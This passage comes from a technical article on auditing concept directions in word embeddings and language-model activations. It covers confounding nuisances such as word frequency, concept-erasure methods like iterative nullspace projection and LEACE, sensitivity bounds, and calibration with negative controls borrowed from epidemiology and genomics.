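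The pronoun result suggests that removing the component helped, but not that the component represented frequency. The best component to remove was the second in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec, and the selection procedure never measured frequency. The planted-topic experiment of Xenos and colleagues had a better safeguard because it measured steering separately. Their oracle's cosine with the topic direction was zero by construction, but its steering score could have failed to improve.

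### Side effects in the control pairs

Noise averages out as the analyst adds control pairs, but a side effect that all the pairs share does not. Suppose u is formality, and the frequency controls are synonym pairs in which the rarer word is also more formal. Their average then points along f + 0.5u. The projection subtracts 0.44 times this vector, which leaves 1.0w − 0.04f + 0.08u, so it happens to remove most of the unmeasured nuisance u as well.

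If the rarer synonyms are instead less formal, the average points along f − 0.5u. The projection subtracts only 0.2 times this vector and leaves 1.0w + 0.2f + 0.4u. Half the frequency contamination remains, and the formality contamination grows.

| Direction projected out | Frequency left | u left | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.894 |
| f | 0 | 0.3 | 0.958 |
| 0.8f + 0.6e | 0.144 | 0.3 | 0.933 |
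| f + 0.5u | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.996 |
| f − 0.5u | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.913 |

Held-out synonyms would score zero on average in both of the last two cases, because they have the same side effect as the synonyms that supplied the direction. Only a different kind of control can reveal the problem, such as pairs that change only frequency, which would have a ratio of about −0.02 in the lucky case and 0.07 in the unlucky one. Subtracting matched synonyms instead of projecting them out would remove frequency completely but leave 0.1u in the lucky case or 0.5u in the unlucky one. With 0.5u left, the adjusted direction is exactly as far from w as the original.

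Control pairs can also change the target slightly. If the average control difference is 0.4f + 0.1w, projecting it out leaves roughly 0.85w − 0.21f + 0.3u. The direction then tilts towards common words instead of rare ones, and its cosine with w is 0.917, compared with 0.958 for clean controls.

Estimating nuisances from other material leaves similar uncertainty. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes question content, such as the branch of mathematics, from a steering vector. It estimates the content directions by giving the model the question alone, and calls this a heuristic because the unwanted content may not lie in those directions. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests projecting out the output vectors of the answer labels. This would miss any part of a label preference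 that lies along other directions in the model's middle layers.

### Nuisances missing from a regression

Regression has its own version of the problem. Let xᵢ be the measured frequency gap in pair i and uᵢ the amount by which the unmeasured nuisance changes. Suppose the difference vectors follow

dᵢ = α + B_x xᵢ + B_u uᵢ + εᵢ

where α is the uncontaminated gender vector. The unmeasured change may itself depend partly on the frequency gap:

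uᵢ = π₀ + π₁xᵢ + rᵢ

Here π₀ is the change in a pair with no frequency gap, π₁ is the additional change per unit of gap, and rᵢ is unrelated to the gap and averages zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dᵢ = (α + B_u π₀) + (B_x + B_u π₁)xᵢ + (B_u rᵢ + εᵢ)

An analyst who regresses on frequency alone therefore estimates an intercept of α + B_u π₀. The unmeasured nuisance contributes B_u(π₀ + π₁x̄) to the plain average, and adjustment removes only B_u π₁x̄, the part that the frequency gap predicts.

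The table shows four lists with a mean frequency gap of 2 and a mean unmeasured change of 0.3.

| How the unmeasured nuisance varies | π₀ | π₁ | Amount left in the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the frequency gap | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Partly with the frequency gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independently of the frequency gap | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Less in pairs with larger frequency gaps | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

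Word length might fit the second row, since rarer words tend to be longer. The suffix "-ess" fits the third row if every pair adds it, because the suffix then changes by the same amount regardless of the frequency gap. In the fourth row, adjustment makes the contamination worse. The fitted regression doesn't reveal the problem in any of these cases, because it can't distinguish gender from the part of a nuisance that is constant across pairs.

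### Inaccurate frequency counts

The regression also assumes accurate frequency measurements. Analysts usually count words in a public corpus, which may differ from the model's training data, and the count for an ambiguous word combines its meanings. If the errors are random, they shrink the estimated slope, multiplying it by the reliability of the measured gaps, which is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. With a reliability of 0.8, the regression removes 80 percent of the contamination, leaving 0.08f of the 0.4f in the earlier example. A reliability of 0.4 would leave 0.24f.

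Reliability depends on the word list as well as the corpus. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the measurement errors and 0.2 for the true gaps, reliability is 0.8. If the standard deviation of the true gaps is also 0.1, reliability falls to 0.5.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often such errors lead to false conclusions. In their example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. They simulated 120 days on which people rated the heat with a reliability of 0.4. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the ratings reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant, whereas controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a spurious relationship 92 percent of the time.

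Westfall and Yarkoni then calculated false-positive rates for other conditions. The correlations in the table are between the confounder and the predictor, and between the confounder and the outcome. A sound test would have a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

| Sample size | Correlations | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
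| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate approaches 100 percent as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the confounding that the adjustment missed. The risk is greatest at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Very reliable measurements let the regression adjust properly, while very unreliable ones hide all relationships, including spurious ones, if the predictor is as unreliable as the confounder.

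Contamination that remains after adjustment can matter even when the direction comes from only 11 word pairs, because analysts often apply the direction to a large vocabulary. Suppose someone scores 30,000 words on an adjusted gender direction and finds that technical terms lean male. If technical terms also differ from other words in frequency, a small frequency component left in the direction could explain the result. With that many words, even a correlation of 0.02 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

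Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. These models require either several measurements of the confounder, such as word frequency counts from two corpora, or an assumed reliability. If the reliability is assumed, they advise trying a range of values to see where the conclusion changes. Accounting for measurement error also requires a larger sample. In one of their simulations, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80 percent power took about 200 observations when the confounder was measured perfectly, 400 at a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 at 0.4.

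Two corpora help less if they share errors. Both might contain too little fiction compared with the training data, for example, and so undercount the same words. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) warns that when errors correlate with each other or with other variables, adjustment can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or increase it. It also advises against dividing a continuous variable into coarse categories, which adds measurement error. Labeling words "common" or "rare" would therefore leave more contamination than using their log frequencies.

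### Gender in debiased word vectors

Other researchers have removed a property from all the word vectors, instead of from one concept direction, and then checked whether they could still detect it in the vectors. The unwanted property is usually gender, which corresponds to frequency in the running example. A well-known method estimates a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and projects it out of the vector of every word that is not inherently gendered.

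Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word2vec embeddings after this treatment. They clustered the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female. None of these words had any projection left on the gender direction, yet the clustering still separated the two groups with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before treatment. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words, and it predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. In a second set of embeddings, whose developers had tried to confine gender to a single coordinate during training, accuracy was 85.6 percent for clustering and 96.5 percent for the classifier.

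Words that had shared a stereotype were still close to one another. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards explicitly feminine words, but it remained near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. However, some of the remaining structure may be ordinary meaning, since caring professions resemble one another for reasons other than gender. A classifier could use that resemblance to predict which words had leaned female.

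Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded with a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, project out the direction it uses, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat. After 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. A nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. Whether gender seemed to be gone therefore depended on which classifier was used.

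Ravfogel and colleagues also compared directions found by classifiers with directions taken from word pairs. Removing ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing the difference vectors of ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7 percent. A short list of frequency controls may likewise capture only part of how a model represents frequency. This matters less for scores along a single concept direction than for whole vectors, because frequency information affects such a score only if it lies along that direction.

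More recent methods also target nonlinear traces. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one of them on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled by gender and profession. After removal, three additional types of classifier predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender, and they still identified the profession 73 to 75 percent of the time. On another data set with a baseline of 50.1 percent, a neural network reached 52.9 percent, but a method that compares each item with its nearest neighbors reached 57.3 percent, so it is still worth using several types of classifier.

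A property can also seem absent when the model still encodes it but no longer shows it in its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 16 features, then trained them to suppress one while keeping the part of the network that encodes it fixed. In 100 models where the feature shared an axis with another, the suppressed output was almost always zero. It distinguished inputs with the feature from those without it no better than chance, scoring 0.505 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815. Restoring the bias did not help when the encoding could change at the same rate as the rest of the network.

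### Removal that damages the target

Removing more of a nuisance can also remove more of the target. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a nuisance is linearly removed exactly when the edited vectors have zero covariance with it. For frequency, the direction to remove is the covariance between the word vectors and frequency over the whole vocabulary, rather than an average over control pairs. Apart from a constant shift, LEACE's formula is the earlier projection formula with this covariance as N and the inverse covariance matrix of the vectors as M. The guarantee covers only linear predictors and the frequency measure the analyst used.

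Unlike control pairs, the method also doesn't hold gender fixed. If feminine words are rarer on average across the vocabulary, the covariance with frequency includes some gender, so projecting it out removes some gender too.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that learned directions have a similar weakness. Suppose a classifier has to predict gender from vectors that encode gender and profession separately, and gender alone is enough for perfect accuracy. If profession correlates with gender in the examples closest to the decision boundary, giving profession some weight moves those examples further from the boundary. Common training methods tend to produce wider margins, so the learned gender direction contains some profession. Projecting out this direction mixes the two properties, and a profession classifier that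 previously ignored gender can begin to depend on it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted property, so removing it should have made no difference. In one data set, the classifier had to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation words were correlated with contradiction, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Stopping early was also unsafe. In a synthetic data set where the unwanted property was sentence length, projection made a classifier that had not used length sensitive to it. By the time its accuracy began to drop, changing the length alone shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

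They recommend checking that a removal method leaves a clean classifier clean. An analyst can run the same check on a concept direction. Suppose the control pairs point along f + 0.25w, as in the earlier example where the controls also changed gender slightly. Projecting this vector out of a clean gender direction w leaves about 0.94w − 0.24f, so the adjustment has introduced frequency. A direction built from target pairs of equal frequency can serve as the clean one. If frequency controls of a different kind score near zero on it before the adjustment but not afterwards, the adjustment introduced the contamination.

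Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that the most serious problems are specific to deletion and don't apply to all editing. They altered how BERT, an early language model, represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They tested the result with classifiers trained on separate data, in which the subject's number was independent of that of a nearby noun. On a scale from 0 to 1, iterative nullspace projection, which deletes number information, had a completeness of 0.33. A method that used the same directions to switch singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00. It affected the nearby noun only slightly more, with a selectivity of 0.72 compared with 0.78.

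The low score for deletion may partly come from the test. Canby and colleagues suggest that the score may be low because the test classifiers had not been trained on anything like the edited vectors, which lack grammatical number in a way that no English noun does. Every word also has a frequency, so the same problem could arise when testing whether frequency is gone from whole vectors. Scoring held-out control pairs on an adjusted concept direction avoids this problem because it leaves the word vectors unchanged.

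*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method meant to limit the damage by removing all covariance with one label while keeping covariance with another exactly as it was. For instance, it could remove frequency from word vectors while preserving their covariance with gender. The benefit disappears if an unregularized linear classifier is retrained on the vectors, because its predictions are the same as they would be after LEACE. The method therefore helps mainly when the model that uses the vectors stays fixed.

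Deleting one direction while leaving another intact can greatly amplify noise when the two overlap strongly. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that does this must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This minimum is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9.

The amount of damage also depends on the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that erasing gender completely from representations of the Bias in Bios texts can leave substantial information about profession. Less of that information was lost from LLaMA and DeepSeek representations than from BERT representations, which suggests that the newer models keep gender and profession more separate.

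## Estimating contamination from unmeasured nuisances

Control pairs can't reveal a nuisance that nobody has thought of, and adjusting for frequency doesn't remove it from the direction. An analyst can still estimate how much it might contaminate the direction, using methods that come mostly from epidemiology, economics and genomics. Each method replaces the missing measurement with an assumption.

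### Hiding a measured nuisance

One way to learn whether adjustment reaches unknown nuisances is to pretend not to know about a familiar one.

1. Set aside the control pairs and gap measurements for one nuisance, such as word length.
2. Adjust the concept direction for all the other measured nuisances.
3. Score the word-length controls on the direction before and after this adjustment.
4. Repeat with each nuisance in turn.

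Guertin, Rahme and LeLorier (2016), in *Performance of the high-dimensional propensity score in adjusting for unmeasured confounders*, ran such a test on the records of 404,129 patients who had started taking statins. Patients on high doses were sicker than those on low doses. The researchers matched the two groups once with all the records and once with hospital records alone, which hid seven of the 18 characteristics they planned to check. Before matching, four of those seven differed between the groups by more than 0.1 standard deviations, the usual limit. Matching with hospital records alone brought all 18 within the limit, but the seven hidden characteristics still differed by 0.036 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.007 after matching with all the records.

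The hidden characteristics improved because other records served as proxies for them. A hospital diagnosis of heart disease, for example, helps predict who takes beta-blockers. Word pairs may offer fewer proxies. Projection reduces an unmeasured nuisance only to the extent that its direction overlaps with the directions removed. If rarity and length have a cosine of 0.5 and only length contaminates the gender direction, projecting out rarity lowers the length score by a quarter, the square of the cosine. With a cosine of 0.1, the score would fall by only 1 percent. Because whitening leaves most directions nearly perpendicular, projection will rarely reduce an unmeasured nuisance by much.

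For regression, the analyst can run the test without the word vectors by regressing the hidden gap on the other gaps. The intercept is again the amount that adjustment would leave behind, although this estimate would be rough with 11 pairs.

The test is informative about unknown nuisances only if they resemble the hidden one. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) formalises a similar idea by assuming that the variables researchers observe are drawn at random from a larger set. Analysts of word pairs instead start with nuisances that are easy to think of and measure, so the ones they miss may be unusual in other ways too. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistical literature that bias from observed factors need not be informative about bias from unobserved ones. A failed test is therefore more informative than a successful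 one. If adjustment can't correct for word length when length is hidden, there is little reason to trust it to correct for an unknown nuisance.

The planted-topic experiment of Xenos and colleagues is the closest test on concept directions, because their method removed most of the topic without topic labels. A harder test would hide a naturally occurring nuisance and adjust for the rest. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has suitable data, including the frequency, length and vector norm of the tokens in a small model, Pythia-160M. It uses these properties to build matched controls for word categories, but doesn't run this harder test.

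### Bounding an omitted nuisance

Researchers can also use measured variables to gauge how strong an unmeasured one might be. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which they leave out one observed variable at a time, calculate the resulting error, and treat it as the error that an equally strong unmeasured confounder would cause.

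*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Cornfield and colleagues used the underlying argument in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. A confounder could explain the link only if it made people nine times as likely to smoke, and none of the proposed confounders came close. The same reasoning can also weaken a finding. Several observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against cardiovascular disease, but a confounder with an odds ratio of only 1.13 could have explained this, and later trials found the opposite effect.

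A similar bound for concept directions follows from the linear model. Suppose adjustment removes every measured nuisance completely, and let s be the strength of the strongest one relative to the concept. If a single unmeasured nuisance is k times as strong and perpendicular to the concept, the adjusted direction's cosine with the concept is

cosine = 1 / √(1 + k²s²)

In the running example, frequency is the strongest measured nuisance, with s = 0.4.

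| Strength relative to frequency, k | Cosine with the concept | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.981 | 11° |
| 1 | 0.928 | 22° |
| 2 | 0.781 | 39° |
| 3 | 0.640 | 50° |

The unmeasured nuisance in the example has a strength of 0.3, so the true cosine is 0.958, higher than the 0.928 that the analyst would calculate for k = 1. Solving the formula for k shows how strong a nuisance would have to be to do serious damage. It would need a strength of 0.48, or 1.2 times that of frequency, to bring the cosine below 0.9.

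There may also be several unmeasured nuisances. In the general formula, c is the length of their sum relative to the concept, and ρ is the cosine between that sum and the concept:

cosine = (1 + cρ) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ)

If c is below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − c²) for any ρ, so it is at least 0.917 when c = 0.4. Three nuisances of strength 0.4 would leave a cosine of 0.822 if they were perpendicular to each other and 0.640 if they all pointed the same way. The assumed number of nuisances can therefore matter as much as their strength.

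In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a widely used version of this method for linear regression. They show that the bias depends on how strongly the omitted confounder is associated with the treatment and with the outcome. In their example, they estimate that being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur made people more favourable to peace. A confounder equally important for injuries and attitudes would have to explain 13.9 percent of the remaining variation in each to reduce this estimate to zero. Gender is a natural benchmark because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77 percent of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32 percent, which would no longer be statistically significant.

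For word pairs, the two associations correspond to how much a nuisance changes within the target pairs and how strongly the model represents each unit of change. An analyst can judge these separately. For example, if a nuisance changes half as much as frequency but the model represents it three times as strongly, then k = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Cinelli and Hazlett also warn that omitting a confounder can distort the apparent strength of a measured one. In one simulation, the treatment has no effect, and a measured and an omitted confounder are equally strong. Adjusting for the measured one alone gives an estimated effect of 0.5. An informal benchmark based on the measured confounder's observed associations suggests that adjusting for both would lower the estimate only to 0.31, but the correct bound is zero.

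The same problem affects concept directions, because the analyst sees the ratio R and not s. In the running example, R is 0.128. If frequency were the only contamination, this would imply s = 0.38, and the formula would give a cosine of 0.934 for k = 1. But an unmeasured nuisance also takes up part of the direction and lowers R. For matched controls and perpendicular components, the consistent formula is

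cosine = √[(1 − (1 + k²)R) / (1 − R)]

which gives 0.924. The difference is larger for more contaminated directions. With R = 0.3, the naive cosine is 0.837 and the consistent one is 0.756.

Choosing k still requires judgement. Díaz and colleagues advise fixing the range of plausible values before the analysis, which would stop an analyst from choosing a convenient k afterwards. No published study appears to have bounded the angle of a concept direction this way. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) applies a bound of the same product form to embeddings, but it bounds a leftover correlation between two variables. Victor Veitch, who helped introduce the causal inner product, had earlier worked with Zaveri on plots for judging how much bias an unobserved confounder could cause (*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, 2020).

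### Estimating hidden factors from many controls

Genomics researchers often face nuisances that nobody recorded, such as differences between batches of reagents. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed proposed a solution in 2012 that relies on control genes, which the factor of interest should not affect. *Correcting gene expression data* gives the model as

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε

Y holds the activity of every gene in every sample, X the factor of interest (such as a disease) and W the hidden factors. The matrix β holds the effects of X on each gene, α holds the effects of W, and ε is noise. For control genes β is zero, so any pattern they share across samples should come from W. The researcher estimates W from those shared patterns, then regresses all the genes on X and W together.

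This method doesn't require knowing what the hidden factors are, but the control genes have to respond to them. The researcher must also decide how many factors to estimate. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* recommends trying a range of values and reports that estimating too many factors is usually, but not always, harmless.

If word pairs correspond to samples and vector coordinates to genes, a control gene corresponds to a coordinate that gender does not affect, and nobody has a list of such coordinates. It is easier to collect many kinds of control pairs, find the principal components of their difference vectors and project these out. Researchers have tried something similar on concept directions by removing neutral-text components from emotion vectors, but they judged the results by human ratings and steering rather than by nuisance controls.

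A short list of control pairs would not be enough to find the unmeasured nuisance. In the LLaMA-2 example, with its pessimistic assumptions about noise, this nuisance makes up 7.2 percent of the shared part of the target differences. If the control pairs contain it in similar amounts, a standard result on principal components of noisy data implies that the analyst would need about 320 pairs before the leading component even began to point towards it.

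The method also fails when the hidden factor always accompanies the factor of interest. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* notes this for experiments in which batch and biological effect are perfectly confounded. The same problem arises with the suffix "-ess" if every target pair adds it.

Epidemiologists can sometimes correct for a hidden confounder by combining two negative controls. In the influenza example of Shi and colleagues, injuries reveal that vaccinated people have different health habits, but these habits may affect influenza more than injuries, or less. Annual check-ups supply the missing scale, since they reflect the same habits without affecting influenza. In a linear model,

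bias = (vaccination–injury) × (check-up–influenza) / (check-up–injury)

where each term is a regression coefficient. With invented coefficients of −0.05, −0.04 and −0.02, the bias is −0.10. An observed vaccine effect of −0.16 would then become −0.06. The formula breaks down when check-ups and injuries are unrelated, because the denominator is then zero. Bots and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which measurement error made corrections based on such control exposures unreliable.

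Nobody seems to have tried this on word pairs. It would require a coordinate that responds to the hidden nuisance but not to gender. It would also require a property of the pairs that tracks the nuisance but does not directly affect the coordinate under study.

### Empirical calibration

A large set of negative controls can also show how wrong a method typically is, even if the source of the error remains unknown. Tian, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Instrumental Variables in Propensity Score Models*, compared 20,474 new users of the anticoagulant dabigatran with 56,648 new users of warfarin. They chose 49 outcomes that the two drugs should not affect differently, so the true difference in each was presumably zero. They fitted a normal distribution, called an empirical null distribution, to the 49 estimates. Without adjustment, it had a mean of −0.173 and a standard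 deviation of 0.229. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so that mean corresponds to a risk about 16 percent lower for dabigatran users. Adjusting for all the measured covariates brought the mean to −0.013 and the standard deviation to 0.028.

Results from controls of this kind can contradict those from a simulation. Tian and colleagues simulated outcomes with measured confounders only. In that simulation, adjusting just for covariates that predicted gastrointestinal bleeding, the study's main outcome, gave almost no bias. On the 49 real outcomes, the same adjustment did much worse than using all the covariates, with a mean of −0.089 and a standard deviation of 0.147. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since predictors of bleeding need not predict the other outcomes. Even so, a simulation tests only the confounders included in it, and calibration with a planted nuisance has the same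 limitation.

To calibrate a new result, researchers compare it with the empirical null distribution instead of with zero. Suppose an analyst of word vectors scores many kinds of control on a gender direction, and the mean scores for each kind average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 after allowing for sampling error. Technical terms then score 0.45 higher than other words, with a standard error of 0.1. This difference is 4.5 standard errors from zero, but only (0.45 − 0.1)/√(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.6 standard deviations from the mean of the empirical null, so errors as large as those in the controls could explain it.

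Calibration assumes the controls represent the full range of biases in the main result. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected in 2016 that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when this assumption is false, and that calibration makes real effects harder to detect. Bots and colleagues accept both points. They also cite *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* for evidence that calibration works best when unmeasured confounding is the main concern and the controls share it.

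These objections are stronger for word controls, because an analyst builds those controls for nuisances already on a list. The spread of the controls shows how much those nuisances matter, but a nuisance missing from the list may matter much more.

No published study appears to have calibrated a concept direction with many kinds of control. In related work on probes, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) runs the complete procedure on random noise, then tests detection against a null distribution 1.4 times as wide as the theoretical one. This corrects for chance but not for confounding, because the noise contains no nuisances.

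### Comparing independently built pair sets

The remaining approach estimates the same concept from separate sets of pairs that are likely to have different nuisances. For gender, one set could consist of kinship terms, another of occupations that add "-ess" and a third of first names. If each set's contamination is perpendicular to gender and to the contamination of the other sets, the cosine between two estimated directions is the product of their cosines with the true one. Three sets are then enough to estimate how close each is to the truth:

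cos²(v₁, w) = cos(v₁, v₂) × cos(v₁, v₃) / cos(v₂, v₃)

If all three cosines between sets are 0.8, each direction has a cosine of 0.894 with gender.

Disagreement between two estimates of the gender direction can expose a nuisance that nobody listed. The analyst can scale the two directions to the same gender component and subtract one from the other. This cancels gender and leaves contamination and noise. Words with extreme projections onto the difference may suggest what the nuisance is, and the analyst can then build control pairs for it.

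Agreement is harder to interpret, because the sets may share a nuisance. If all three directions equal w + 0.3u, they agree perfectly, yet each is 17 degrees from gender. Suppose each set also has a nuisance of its own with strength 0.4. The cosines between sets are then 0.872, and the formula estimates each direction's cosine with gender as 0.934, when it is actually 0.894. Averaging the three directions raises the actual cosine to 0.935, but averaging any number of such sets could not raise it above 0.958, because they all contain u. Agreement is more convincing when the expected biases run in opposite directions, for example if the feminine word is rarer in one set and more common in another.

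Sampling noise also makes sets disagree. Under the pessimistic assumptions for LLaMA-2, two sets of 11 pairs with identical contamination would have an expected cosine of only about 0.12. The analyst should therefore compare the cosine between sets with the cosine between random halves of the same set, adjusting for set size.

Noël's results meet this standard, since his directions for recognising an evaluation differed far more across phrasings than across tasks. The choice of phrasing also affected whether measured evaluation awareness rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, it rose for 21 of the 36 combinations of phrasings and fell for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lay within the range of trends across these combinations.

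The prompts Noël used to test the directions also illustrate a shared confound. Their wording alone nearly separates the two classes, so several directions that respond to prompt format could do well on them and agree with each other without representing evaluation.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a similar comparison for probes. It often trains a probe on one grammatical phenomenon, such as the use of words like "any" and "ever", and tests it on another, such as verb agreement. A clue specific to "any" should not help with verb agreement. But ungrammatical sentences of both kinds may also be less probable than grammatical ones, so a probe that measured probability could pass this test.

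### What an audit should report

Cinelli and Hazlett propose a short table of sensitivity measures to accompany every regression. An audit of a concept direction needs a longer one.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pairs | All target, control and held-out pairs, how the analyst chose them, and which share words |
| Gaps | The mean and spread of each measured nuisance's gap in the target and control lists |
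| Inner product | The matrix and the vocabulary used to compute it, with R under the ordinary inner product for comparison |
| Detection limit | The smallest contamination that the test finds 80 percent of the time |
| Held-out scores | Means and intervals for target pairs and for each kind of control separately |
| Before and after adjustment | Scores of the same held-out controls and positive controls on both directions |
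| Unmeasured nuisances | The assumed k and the resulting cosine, along with results for each independent pair set |

A report of a p-value should include the number of random draws, because that number limits how small the p-value can be. With the 20 permutations in *Learning to Read Out*, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

Processing choices that seem minor can also affect the scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description but different in details such as which layers to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in the scores, far more than the choice of model did. For steering experiments, Wu and colleagues recommend expressing the steering strength as a fraction of the length of the model's own activations and checking that a direction for the competing concept reverses the effect.

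Intervals for adjusted scores need to include the uncertainty of the adjustment. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted an estimate of the effect of surface differences between the texts. In four audits, this estimate varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the estimate as exact, and 0.0745 when he included its uncertainty. For a concept direction, the analyst can include this uncertainty by re-estimating the nuisance direction in every bootstrap draw.
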